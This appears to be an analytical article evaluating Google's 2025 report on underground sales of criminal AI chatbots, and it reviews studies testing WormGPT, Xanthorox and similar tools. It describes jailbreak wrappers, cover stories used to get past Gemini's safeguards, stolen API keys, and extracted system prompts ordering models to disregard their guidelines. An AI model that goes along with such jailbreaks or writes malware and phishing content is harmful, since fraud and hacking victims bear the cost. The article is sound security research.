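# Google's November 2025 survey of the underground market for malicious AI tools

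## The report and the criminal AI tools that came before it

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hackers, from government spies to criminal gangs. On 5 November 2025 it published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report on how hackers use artificial intelligence. In it, GTIG claimed that the underground market for illicit AI tools had "matured" that year, and that the tools on sale were making it easier for less sophisticated criminals to get started. This market runs on underground forums, online message boards where criminals trade software, stolen data and advice.

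The claim matters because many more people would like to steal from a stranger's bank account than can write the software to do it. A chatbot sold by monthly subscription would increase the number of dangerous people if it made up for their lack of skill, but not if it barely worked or never arrived after the buyer had paid.

### Two reports in one year

The November report updated *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). For that study, GTIG reviewed the requests that known government-backed hackers and propagandists had typed into Gemini, Google's AI model. Hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used it, mostly for routine tasks such as debugging code, translating and looking things up. GTIG concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer" that some people made it out to be.

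GTIG's January study covered financially motivated criminals in a single box. In it, GTIG called the market for malicious large language models "burgeoning" and gave two examples, FraudGPT and WormGPT. (A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on text that writes prose and computer code on request.) Ten months later, GTIG wrote that the market had "matured".

The November report has four key findings:

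1. Some malware, meaning software written to spy on, damage or steal from a computer, now calls on an LLM while it runs and can generate or rewrite code on the spot.
2. Hackers get past Gemini's safeguards with a cover story, for instance by posing as students in a hacking competition.
3. The underground market for AI tools matured in 2025, with multiple products that each offer help with several criminal tasks.
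4. State-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran and China continue to use Gemini at every stage of an attack, from studying targets to carrying off data.

The underground market takes up only two pages of the PDF edition of GTIG's report, including a table and a chart. Most of the rest covers new malware and government hackers, such as APT28, a Russian state-backed group that used an LLM-driven program called PROMPTSTEAL to steal documents in Ukraine.

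GTIG also had a different kind of evidence for the market than for the other findings. It had samples of the malware and could take them apart. It could read what the state hackers asked Gemini, because they were typing into Google's own product. For the market it had forum posts. Google's response differed too. Where hackers had misused Gemini, Google disabled their accounts and strengthened the model's defences. On the market, Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that Google has no direct way to stop criminals from developing their own AI tools, so it monitors what they sell. (Sandra Joyce is the vice-president in charge of Google's threat intelligence.)

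The series has carried on since, most recently with an edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November 2026.

### How to build a criminal chatbot

Most people use an LLM through a chat window. Other programs connect to it over the internet through an API. The company that runs the model issues each customer an API key, a code that gives the program access and identifies the customer to bill. A thief who has the key can use the model through an account in the owner's name, and the owner receives the charges.

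Criminals mostly want mundane things from an LLM. They want text for phishing, which uses messages and websites to trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. In business email compromise, a lucrative kind of phishing, the criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks an employee to pay a fake invoice. Criminals also want code for malware and help with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker do things the software's makers never intended.

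Commercial models come with safeguards against all this. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual ones. The company publishes rules on what users may do. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using human feedback and testers who try to make it misbehave. It may also run a separate filter that checks the content as the model produces it. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model answers anyway. As companies find and block popular jailbreaks, users write new ones.

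No safeguard of this kind can be completely reliable, because the model has only the text of a request to go on. A student in a hacking competition and an intruder partway into a company's network can ask the same question. GTIG noted that the requests its own model received under a competition cover story would have been harmless from a real competitor.

Someone who wants to sell a chatbot without the refusals has three options, and they differ enormously in effort.

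The hardest approach is to train a model. Almost no one can build an LLM from scratch, so in practice this means fine-tuning, which is taking a model that somebody else has released and training it further on, say, malware code and phishing emails. That still takes data, computing power and expertise. In *Hype vs. Reality*, a 2023 study for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini estimated that even a dedicated team would need months to produce one customised model.

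Running an uncensored open-weight model is much easier. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Hobbyists and researchers then remove the model's refusals, or start from a version that never had any. The seller puts the result on a server and adds a chat window and a logo. No AI company can cut the seller off, because the seller isn't using any company's service. However, customers could download the same model for free, which is a commercial drawback for the seller.

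A wrapper takes the least work to make. It passes the user's requests to someone else's commercial model under a new name, adding a jailbreak to each one, and the seller may run the traffic through a stolen account or API key. A wrapper is about as capable as the underlying model, which can be very capable, but it stops working when the company closes the account or blocks the jailbreak. It can still be worth buying. Sancho and Ciancaglini discuss a $10 product called Evil-GPT that, according to one forum user, needed an OpenAI key to work. They thought it might have been a bargain if the price had included an untraceable key and an up-to-date jailbreak.

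All three look the same to a customer, who sees only a chat window, so sellers have good reason to say they trained their own model even if they are selling a wrapper.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

The two names in GTIG's January box date from the summer of 2023. AI was far weaker then than what anyone can use now, and the original WormGPT lasted about two months. But the original tools set the pattern for how people sell such tools and how the press and security companies write about them.

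A programmer who called himself "Last" announced WormGPT on an English-language hacking forum in March 2023 and released it in June. He offered it as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff", with unlimited text, privacy and no censorship. It became famous in July, after Kelley (2023), in *WormGPT*, tested it for the email-security company SlashNext by asking it to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. The Record quoted the verdict that the email was "not only remarkably persuasive but also strategically cunning". This was one opinion of one email, and it came from a company that sells protection against such emails. Two readers who saw the email reprinted on a news site found it laughable, and one said it had "pretty much all the red flags".

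Krebs on Security (2023), the news site run by the reporter Brian Krebs, traced "Last" through his old forum names to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old in Portugal. Morais said that roughly 200 customers had paid, that other coders had done about two thirds of the work, and that WormGPT used GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest LLMs at the time had hundreds of billions. He also said that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak. He said a big dataset set WormGPT apart, but he did not describe it in detail.

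Morais also told Krebs that he had started blocking subjects such as financial crime and ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and that he wanted WormGPT to be a force for good. In the same weeks, posting as "Last", he was assuring forum users that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus programs could not detect. The two descriptions conflict, and anyone who saw only the adverts would have got the more alarming one.

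Reported prices for WormGPT differ a little. Lin and colleagues list it at €109 a month. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw €100 a month, €550 a year, and €5,000 for a private installation. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, gives a range of €60 to €100 a month. These prices are not high for business software, but they are high for a tool that its maker said performed like a jailbroken ChatGPT.

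The end came on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs's article appeared. The seller stopped sales and blamed media exposure.

FraudGPT had appeared in the meantime, and the security company Netenrich reported that it had been circulating on the messaging app Telegram since 22 July 2023. The seller, known as "CanadianKingpin" according to The Decoder, promised help with spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person), hacking tools and carding (the criminal use of stolen payment cards). The Hacker News (2023) gave its price as $200 a month, $1,000 for six months or $1,700 for a year. However, Sancho and Ciancaglini found it for $90 a month on a channel whose owner claimed to be only a reseller, and Lin and colleagues list it at €90.

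Such different prices for the same subscription within a few weeks are a little suspicious, but there are better reasons to doubt FraudGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini looked for proof that it worked and found only promotional material and the seller's demonstration videos. The reseller was also offering DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, which had all appeared within days of one another. If WormGPT alone had taken a team several months to build, four separate custom models at once were not plausible. Sancho and Ciancaglini guessed that all four, if they did anything, were wrappers around ChatGPT or Google's chatbot of the time, running on stolen accounts. By August the offers had disappeared from the channel.

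Lin and colleagues paid for both WormGPT and FraudGPT but never received access to either. WormGPT must have existed, since SlashNext had used it, but it is less clear whether FraudGPT did.

This makes the two tools odd examples for GTIG to have picked in January 2025, 17 months after WormGPT's maker closed it. GTIG was describing forum posts from 2023 and 2024, and both names did appear in them, but its description of an "uncensored" model "capable of developing malware" could have come from the advert.

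### A name anyone can use

People kept selling WormGPT after it closed. In 2024 Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* recorded criminal shops offering three variants, an "original", an "advanced" and an "ultimate". Trend Micro's researchers, who now publish as TrendAI, judged that year that criminals seemed to have given up on training their own models and were jailbreaking existing ones. Simonovich, a researcher at the network-security company Cato Networks, then gained access to two more WormGPTs, which different sellers had advertised in October 2024 and February 2025. One was a wrapper around Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other ran on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

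Another tool, "WormGPT 4", was on sale when GTIG's November report came out. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates its first sales campaigns to about 27 September 2025, at $50 a month or $220 for life. Its developers would not say whether they had trained a model or were just using a jailbreak. In June 2026, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) described "WormGPT" as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI and said the products then using the name shared no code with the 2023 original.

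Rapid7, another security company, also warned against mistaking this activity for a "stable or fully mature criminal market". GTIG had said seven months earlier that the market had matured. The two may mean different things by maturity, and the assessment depends heavily on whether one judges a market by its advertisements, its products or what its customers do. In 2023, WormGPT's seller promised undetectable malware and claimed about 200 customers. The product was a small open model with some extra training. GTIG's survey relied on advertisements and the forum discussion around them, which may not show whether the tools work or whether their buyers have become more dangerous.

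## What the advertisements show

GTIG's analysts follow English- and Russian-language underground forums, where they read advertisements for AI tools and the discussions around them. From the advertisements, Google Threat Intelligence Group compiled a table of six capabilities that sellers claim for their tools, with a criminal use for each:

| What sellers advertise | What Google expects criminals to do with it |
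|---|---|
| Deepfakes and image generation | Make bait for phishing, or get past the identity checks that banks run on new customers |
| Malware generation | Write malware for a particular purpose, or improve existing malware |
| Phishing kits and phishing support | Write more engaging bait, or send phishing emails to more people |
| Research and reconnaissance | Look up and summarise security concepts or general topics |
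| Technical support and code generation | Learn new skills, or write code more efficiently |
| Vulnerability exploitation | Get published research, or search for flaws that already exist |

(A deepfake is a convincing fake image, video or recording of a person.)

Some of the advertised capabilities are much more modest than their labels. Google describes "vulnerability exploitation" as supplying published research or searching for existing flaws, rather than breaking into computers. That can still do damage, because many organisations are slow to fix known flaws. "Reconnaissance" normally means studying a target before an attack, but here it means summarising general topics, which any free chatbot will do. Creating malware and making deepfakes that beat identity checks are more serious, and a mainstream AI company would try to block both.

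The uses in the table are Google's interpretation. In its account of the market, Google doesn't describe any criminal using an advertised tool for any of them.

Almost every notable tool's advertisement mentioned phishing. Help with phishing is the easiest promise for a seller to keep, because LLMs write fluent text in many languages. A mainstream chatbot may well write, without any jailbreak, an email asking an employee to pay a fake invoice, because it looks much like a request to pay a real one. Even a crude wrapper can help with phishing, so the claim is weak evidence that a tool is advanced.

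GTIG put the names of the tools in a chart. HEAL Security's *List of AI Tools Promoted by Threat Actors in Underground Forums* (2025), a repost of a news article about the chart, lists WormGPT, FraudGPT, Evil-GPT, Xanthorox AI and NYTHEON AI among the most prominent. The article mixes Google's findings with prices and statistics from other sources, so some of the names may not be Google's either. If the list is right, three of the five names go back to 2023 and two are newer. NYTHEON's seller offered a set of six specialised models built on open ones. Xanthorox's seller claimed to run his own private model, which GTIG later found to be untrue.

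The old names WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT also dominate forum discussions, making up 60% of all product mentions in fifty threads about criminal AI products, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*.

### How the sellers charge

Many developers offer a free version with advertisements. Subscribers who pay more get more features, such as image generation or access through an API or the chat service Discord. API access is probably the most useful of these to a criminal with some programming skill, who could connect the tool to other software and produce phishing emails in bulk.

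Sellers also use the sales language of legitimate AI companies. GTIG found them promising more efficient workflows and offering guidance to prospective customers. GTIG quoted no examples, but Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), a survey by another security company, reproduces several advertisements that fit the description. The seller of a chatbot called MessiahGPT offers 50 free queries without registration and paid plans from $8 a month. His advertisement includes a comparison table, as a software company's might, which lists crimes that MessiahGPT will help with and that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large refuse to.

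GTIG gave no prices. Other companies' figures suggest that the tools are cheap, though prices vary widely. Group-IB, which investigates cybercrime, found at least three active vendors charging between $30 and $200 a month. Rapid7 (2026) cautioned that prices in this market are only indicative, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

### From advertisements to a "matured" market

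GTIG never defines "matured". As evidence, it cites multiple tools that each support several stages of an attack, and sellers who price and promote them like established products. The pricing is relevant because a seller who expected to disappear in a month would have less reason to maintain a free version and several paid ones.

But WormGPT and FraudGPT already came with several price plans in 2023, and FraudGPT's seller promised help with several kinds of crime in one subscription. Free versions with advertisements may be newer. GTIG would have to compare 2025 with an earlier year to show that the market matured in 2025 in particular, and it published no figures for either year.

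Sophos, another security company, reported on ten criminal chatbots in November 2023 and found only three new ones over the following year on the forums it studied. Compared with that baseline, GTIG's "multiple" would indicate rapid growth in 2025 if it means twenty new tools, but little change if it means four.

A bigger problem is that a swindler would write the same advertisement as a seller with a working product. Lin and colleagues paid for access to FraudGPT and never received it. Professional-looking price lists are easy to copy, so they are poor evidence that a working product exists.

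Even a real product may have few customers. Group-IB put the customer base of the vendors it identified at more than 1,000 users, several times the 200 or so that WormGPT's maker claimed in 2023. If 1,000 users all paid, the vendors would together take in between $30,000 and $200,000 a month, which would be a decent income for a few programmers but very little for an industry.

### The lower barrier

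GTIG also claims that these tools make it easier for less skilled criminals to get started. It seems to reason that the tools are easy to get and do work that used to take skill, so people with little money or skill can now attempt more.

Google's wording varies in strength. GTIG wrote in the body of the report that the tools "can enable" low-level criminals to carry out more frequent, effective and complex intrusions. The key findings describe the tools as "lowering the barrier to entry". On the same day, Joyce wrote that the market's development "has lowered" it. Forum advertisements mostly bear on whether the tools can have these effects, rather than whether they already have.

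The advertisements are decent evidence about whether criminals can afford these tools. If the free versions are real, a criminal with no budget can try one. It is harder to tell from the advertisements whether the tools make up for a lack of skill. A tool makes a novice more dangerous only if it works and the novice can use what it produces. A novice with working malware still has to get it onto a victim's computer, avoid detection and turn the result into cash. The tool also has to provide help the novice couldn't get elsewhere, for instance from a free uncensored open-weight model.

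GTIG also observed that many of the AI tools promised similar capabilities to conventional criminal tools, which weakens its conclusion that AI tools lower the barrier to entry. Criminals have sold ready-made phishing kits and malware to unskilled buyers for many years, so the barrier was already fairly low. An AI tool could still lower it further because, unlike a fixed kit, it can answer follow-up questions and adapt its output to a particular victim. But GTIG doesn't compare novices using AI tools with novices using conventional kits, which is the relevant comparison.

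In February 2026, GTIG repeated that the tools can help low-level criminals, but added that financially motivated criminals "have not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tooling". It wrote that these criminals were struggling to build custom models and relied on mature ones such as Gemini. Both claims can be true, since a tool that is only a wrapper around Gemini might still help a novice a great deal.

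Finally, GTIG forecast that AI use would become commonplace among criminals, because the tools were becoming more accessible and forum members were discussing AI more. This is the safest of its claims, and it hardly depends on the underground market, since criminals can also use ordinary chatbots. Woollacott (2026) reports in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that by September 2026 Google's researchers were ready to assume that every hacker used AI "in some capacity". This is an assumption rather than a measurement, and it comes from the organisation that made the forecast, but it is plausible given how widely other people use AI.

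The claim that these tools lower the barrier for attackers had also grown by 2026. The headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, is about AI in general, so even if the warning is correct, it doesn't confirm the claim about tools on underground forums.

### What Google left out

GTIG published no count of advertisements, sellers or buyers, and it didn't name the forums or explain how it chose the "notable" tools. "Almost every notable tool" could therefore mean nine out of ten or 45 out of 50. GTIG also didn't report testing any of the tools.

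There may be good reasons for some of this. Naming the forums could help criminals find the accounts that Google's analysts use to read them. Some forums admit only people who pay or find a member to vouch for them, so most outsiders can't match Google's access. Google's analysts have probably seen a lot that they didn't publish. But researchers from Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde have studied criminals' use of AI with CrimeBB, a database that the University of Edinburgh says holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums.

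Google also sells threat intelligence, and it put a link for booking a demonstration at the top of the report. Fear of malicious AI tools helps that business, which is a reason for caution, but GTIG hasn't been consistently alarmist. It played down AI's effect in January 2025 and reported a lack of breakthroughs in February 2026. On the day the November report came out, Billy Leonard of GTIG told Axios that the findings were not a case of "the sky is falling" (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025).

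Other people's retellings often made stronger claims than the report, and so did Google's own publicity. In a short public summary, Google (2025) called the underground tools "sophisticated", a word GTIG doesn't apply to them in its account of the market. The summary also says criminals are "accessing" the markets that offer these tools, while the full report describes what sellers advertise and gives no figures for buyers.

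SiliconANGLE's article *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) reported "dozens" of tools where GTIG had written "multiple". TechRadar's *Google warns criminals are building and selling illicit AI tools* went furthest, saying that criminals "no longer have to be particularly skilled to carry out complex cyberattacks". Axios made a similar claim about unskilled criminals, but added that most attackers don't need AI and still rely on phishing and stolen passwords. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* was among the more careful accounts, calling the tools' capabilities "alleged".

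### Other surveys of the same market

Other security companies have published the kind of numbers that GTIG left out. KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025) counted mentions of "dark AI" tools such as WormGPT in posts the company collects from criminal forums and channels. These rose from 1,632 in 2023 to 5,214 in 2024, an increase of 219%. Mentions of jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots rose more slowly, from 2,747 to 4,167.

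KELA's count covers the year before the one in which GTIG saw the market mature. Sophos found only three new products in roughly the same period as KELA's count, so talk about criminal AI tools can triple while hardly any new tools appear. A mention may be an advertisement, a question, a joke or a complaint. KELA itself reported that many of the tools were scams. In one case, a ransomware group called Kill Security warned other criminals not to pay $200 for a WormGPT, mocked the seller as unskilled and leaked the product's prompt for free. A keyword count would presumably include that warning as more interest in WormGPT.

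The anti-ransomware company Halcyon reported a far steeper rise. Its researchers analysed 4,000 entries, 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five underground markets, and found that posts mentioning AI-powered tools rose 39-fold, from 38 in December to 1,486 in February (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*).

The December figure of 38 mentions looks too low to be a fair starting point. KELA's total for 2024 averages more than 430 a month, so if the December figure were accurate, interest would have fallen sharply within about a year and then surged. It seems more likely that Halcyon searched more narrowly than KELA or collected little data in December. Two months are also too few to establish a trend.

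Halcyon gives a more useful breakdown of what was on sale. Most offers were for jailbroken or stolen accounts on legitimate AI services. These were also the cheapest, starting at ten cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. The rest were criminal LLMs, deepfake tools for identity fraud, and AI-assisted malware and infrastructure, including an automated call centre that supposedly handles 25 languages and adds background office noise. If Halcyon is right, most of the trade is in stolen or altered versions of ordinary products, rather than the tools "purpose-built" for crime that GTIG described.

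Cynthia Kaiser, who leads Halcyon's ransomware research, took the free versions and tiered prices as signs of a sophisticated market, much as GTIG had. She also said the financial barrier to entry was "virtually zero", which is more precise than GTIG's claim because it refers only to money.

Trellix published its survey in August 2026, covering the first half of the year. It contains seven findings, each based on particular advertisements, but no overall count. It includes some of the best evidence that the market has real customers. Within five weeks, one seller of a crypter, a program that disguises malware from antivirus software, released updates, received a public review and got into a dispute over customer support. Another trader, presumably planning to resell them, advertised to buy stolen logins for Anthropic's Claude at prices from $0.50 to $35, depending on the subscription and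 how much of its usage allowance was left. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that hackers discussed by Accenture and Google Cloud researchers at the Black Hat security conference had used MessiahGPT.

Trellix had only the sellers' claims about what the tools can do. It called the claims for three of the products "unverifiable", yet concluded that AI was systematically lowering the barrier to advanced attacks. It conceded that not every buyer would manage a sophisticated attack, but argued that more people could now attempt one.

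The seller of APEX AI, one of those three products, claimed that a customer could enter a target's web domain and get a complete plan for a ransomware attack, with the exact commands for each step. Trellix also found a Russian-language advertisement for a $100-a-month service called APEX-AI, probably its successor. That seller promised novices less, calling the service "a tool, not a wizard." It could easily handle small scripts, he wrote, but serious work required skill with AI, and anyone hoping to get a finished virus from a single prompt should probably look elsewhere.

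## What researchers found when they examined the tools

A few researchers have obtained criminal AI tools and tested them by typing in requests. These tests can show whether a tool complies with harmful requests, whether its answers are usable, and whether they are better than those from a mainstream chatbot or a free model. Nearly every test shows whether the tool complies, but few compare it with the alternatives.

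### Xanthorox

The seller of Xanthorox announced it on a private channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on criminal forums in February 2025. He said he had built his own models, ran them on his own servers and used no outside provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The main attraction was privacy. If no AI company was involved, none could read customers' requests or shut the service down. He charged $300 a month in cryptocurrency.

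He also insisted that Xanthorox was for ethical hacking and security research, and he threatened to ban anyone who used it to make phishing sites. Yet he sold a version called Agentex that supposedly turned a description of ransomware into a ready-to-run program.

*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes hands-on tests by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo for Trend Micro. Xanthorox did not refuse to write malicious code. The researchers asked it for a program that runs concealed code while avoiding some of the behaviour that security software looks for, and for a script that disguises JavaScript. Both did what the researchers had asked and came with clear comments and instructions. The instructions would help a beginner, but a beginner would not have known how to make such technical requests.

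Xanthorox was much worse as a source of information. Its switch for internet access only produced an error message. The model lacked knowledge of fairly recent vulnerabilities, so it couldn't help anyone exploit them. It had no stolen card numbers or passwords to provide, though it offered to write code for sorting through stolen data. The researchers didn't try to make phishing sites, because they would have lost their account. They also couldn't test Agentex.

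The researchers also asked Xanthorox about itself. It readily printed its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The prompt had it play a flirtatious woman, though the researchers couldn't see how that would help anyone commit a crime. It also contained a jailbreak, an instruction to disregard all guidelines and moral limits. This was strange, because someone who has trained his own model shouldn't need a prompt to stop it from refusing requests. When the researchers asked what it ran on, Xanthorox repeatedly named Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's servers.

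A model's description of itself is poor evidence, because models get such details wrong and a developer can tell them what to say. Google, which was in a much better position to know, told Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in "clear violation" of the company's rules. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini. The seller had combined these with free open-source software. Google disabled all the accounts and developer projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

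Customers had therefore paid for privacy, but Google's servers processed at least some of their requests. They may still have had some privacy, since Google presumably saw the seller's account rather than theirs.

GTIG used Xanthorox to illustrate its wider conclusion that criminals struggle to build their own models and have made no breakthrough in AI tooling. It was GTIG's only example of a seller passing off other companies' models as his own. One wrapper doesn't prove that other sellers do the same, but researchers who examined other tools have mostly found that they do.

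### Nine tools from 2023

The most systematic test is the *Malla* study, though its data come from 2023 and its models are now very old. Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums. Only 25 of these advertised criminal LLM services, covering 14 products.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14, two as free samples and seven by paying. One seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT (advertised at $199 a month) but received none of them. Other people paid for WormGPT too, and its two cryptocurrency addresses took in $28,325. Money was still arriving on 12 September 2023, five weeks after the seller had said he was stopping sales.

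To find out which models the tools ran on, the researchers read the source code where they had it. Otherwise they looked at a tool's hosting page or at the data passing between its website and their browser. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name of an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, next to the name of a jailbreak.

The models behind three tools remained uncertain, so the researchers collected 15,114 answers from six candidate models and trained a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) to tell the models apart by their answers. It scored 0.87 on both precision and recall, meaning it was right roughly seven times in eight. It could only pick one of the six candidates, but its results matched the other evidence. In all, the researchers identified the models behind seven tools. Six ran on OpenAI's models and one on an uncensored version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

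For the quality test, Lin and colleagues took 31 prompts from the sellers' own advertisements and put each one to every tool three times. (The whole set of answers they gathered from the nine services came to 1,107 prompt-response pairs.) They then scored the answers in stages:

1. The answer had to be in the right format, such as code when the prompt asked for code.
2. It had to be technically sound. Code had to compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a program. A web page had to work in a browser, and an email had to pass a standard formula for readability.
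3. It had to avoid detection. The researchers checked code and websites with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and emails with a spam filter.

The table shows the share of each tool's answers that passed every stage.

| Tool | Price | Malicious code | Phishing emails | Phishing websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
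| Evil-GPT | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price did not indicate quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and ranked near the bottom, while DarkGPT, which cost less than a dollar for 50 messages, ranked second for code. The figures for emails and websites are rough because they are based on only five prompts of each kind, or about 15 answers per tool. WolfGPT's lead in emails is also less impressive than it looks, because its emails averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other tools, so the spam filter had less text to flag.

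These scores probably overstate how well the tools work. The prompts came from sellers who were showing off what their products did well, and code can compile without doing what the customer wants. The researchers ran a tougher test with two known flaws in a call-centre program called VICIdial. The nine tools produced 50 programs meant to exploit them. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw.

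The tools' phishing was also mediocre. Lin and colleagues showed a mixture of emails and websites to 83 people in an online survey. The participants recognised 78% of the tools' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5 came out. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. However, the participants were generally suspicious, mistaking nearly four in ten genuine emails for phishing, and they couldn't see the senders' addresses. The other hands-on tests were even further from measuring harm to victims.

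### Shorter tests of newer tools

For *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) asked each of two WormGPT variants for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer. Each variant produced both, but he didn't report whether the scripts worked.

One researcher traced two of the tools to Grok and Mixtral by questioning them. He extracted a system prompt from the first that told it to ignore Grok's safeguards. A few days later he extracted a different prompt from the same tool, whose seller had been trying to stop it from revealing its instructions. The second tool's instructions mentioned Mixtral by name, and the technical details it gave about itself matched Mixtral's design. Sellers can also change the underlying model without telling anyone, so a test of such a product can go out of date within days.

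In November 2025, Unit 42 tried WormGPT 4 and a free tool called KawaiiGPT. WormGPT 4 wrote a script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer, and a ransom note with a price that doubled after 72 hours. KawaiiGPT, which took less than five minutes to set up, wrote a ransom note and a phishing email from an invented bank. It also wrote short scripts for stealing a victim's emails and for moving from one computer on a network to another.

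Unit 42 considered the scripts functional but called several of them rudimentary or basic. KawaiiGPT's script for moving between computers logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker must already have a working username and password. System administrators write much the same code in their ordinary work. The phishing email used the subject line "Urgent: Verify Your Account Information", which many people now recognize as a scam and delete.

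Despite this, Unit 42 concluded that such models give "virtually anyone" powers that once belonged to more knowledgeable attackers. That conclusion is far too strong to rest on a handful of prompts. Unit 42 reported no trial with novices and no attempt to use the scripts against a defended network. It also didn't put the same requests to an ordinary chatbot.

### Underground tools against ordinary models

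Between February and April 2025, researchers at the security company Forescout compared more than 50 AI models by giving them the same four tasks. The models were 17 commercial ones, 16 open-source ones and a group from underground sources. Two tasks required the model to find a flaw in a short piece of code, and the other two required it to help write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The tester played an opportunistic attacker with some technical knowledge and gave each model up to five attempts at each task.

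Forescout collected 23 underground tools but could test only 11. Seven were Telegram bots that their makers appeared to have abandoned, though some had offered "lifetime access" for up to $300. The other five required a subscription, which Forescout declined to buy on ethical grounds. Three of the five sellers agreed to run a single prompt as a demonstration, and Forescout didn't think any of the results justified the price. The best of the paid tools may still be better than the ones Forescout tested, though the demonstrations gave little sign of it.

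Six of the 11 underground tools produced a working exploit for the easier task, but none did for the harder one, which three commercial models solved. The open-source models did worst, with no fully correct answer to any task.

Forescout concluded that attackers would do better to use commercial models directly, but its detailed results are slightly more favorable to the underground tools than this suggests. On the second flaw-finding task, seven of the 11 underground tools gave a fully correct answer, compared with four of the 17 commercial models. These numbers are small, however, and several of the underground tools were commercial models under other names. The strongest, WeaponizedGPT, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Four of the 11 were chatbots on FlowGPT, a public website, so calling them "underground" is questionable.

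Some wrappers made their underlying models worse. Telegram limits messages to 4,096 characters, and a few of the bots treated each message as a new conversation, so users could not work through an exploit step by step. One free bot using the name DarkGPT refused the exploit task on ethical grounds. Forescout attributed this to the commercial model it probably relied on.

Commercial models refused less often than sellers of uncensored tools want customers to believe. Sancho and colleagues wrote that commercial chatbots deny any attempt to generate malicious code, but Forescout's testers met few refusals, at least when they presented their work as legitimate security research. Criminals who can present their work the same way have less need for a special tool.

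The successful exploits also required the tester to correct the models' mistakes and steer them away from dead ends, sometimes for hours. Forescout pointed out that a confident wrong answer is most likely to mislead inexperienced attackers, who are also the most likely to rely on AI.

This last finding was soon out of date. Forescout repeated the four tasks in an April 2026 report with eight newer commercial and open-source models. This time the models worked as agents, so they could run commands and test their own code without a person passing messages back and forth. All eight found both flaws, four wrote the easier exploit unaided, and two wrote both exploits. Those two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Some of the improvement came from the new set-up, but a year earlier no open-source model had managed even the easier exploit.

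Safeguards still affected the results of Forescout's 2026 tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks, although an older OpenAI model had completed them the year before. This time, Forescout tested no underground models because it found no convincing candidates.

Writing exploits is only a small part of cybercrime, and a result about exploits may not carry over to fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes tests of how much current LLMs help with fraud and cybercrime in ordinary text conversations. The researchers rated 88.5% of the responses low on actionability, or how far someone could act on them. The models gave more answers when the researchers broke a harmful task into smaller pieces, but those answers were rarely very actionable.

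These results apply to people who make little effort to get past the safeguards. A wrapper with a good jailbreak might do better, so criminal tools may add the most in fraud. Giving the same fraud tasks to a wrapper and its underlying model would be more informative than another demonstration that WormGPT will write a ransom note.

### Why pay for a wrapper?

Tests of code quality don't measure everything a customer gains from these tools. Even a wrapper that adds nothing to the model's abilities saves customers from having to find jailbreaks or open an account in their own name with a company that might report them to the police.

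A criminal developer could avoid AI companies by running an uncensored open-weight model, but the most capable ones need far more computing power than a home computer has. Sancho and colleagues argued that locally hosted models still couldn't match what the big providers offered, which left criminal developers with little choice but to jailbreak commercial ones. Kimi K2.5's results make this less true, at least for criminals who can afford to buy or rent the hardware.

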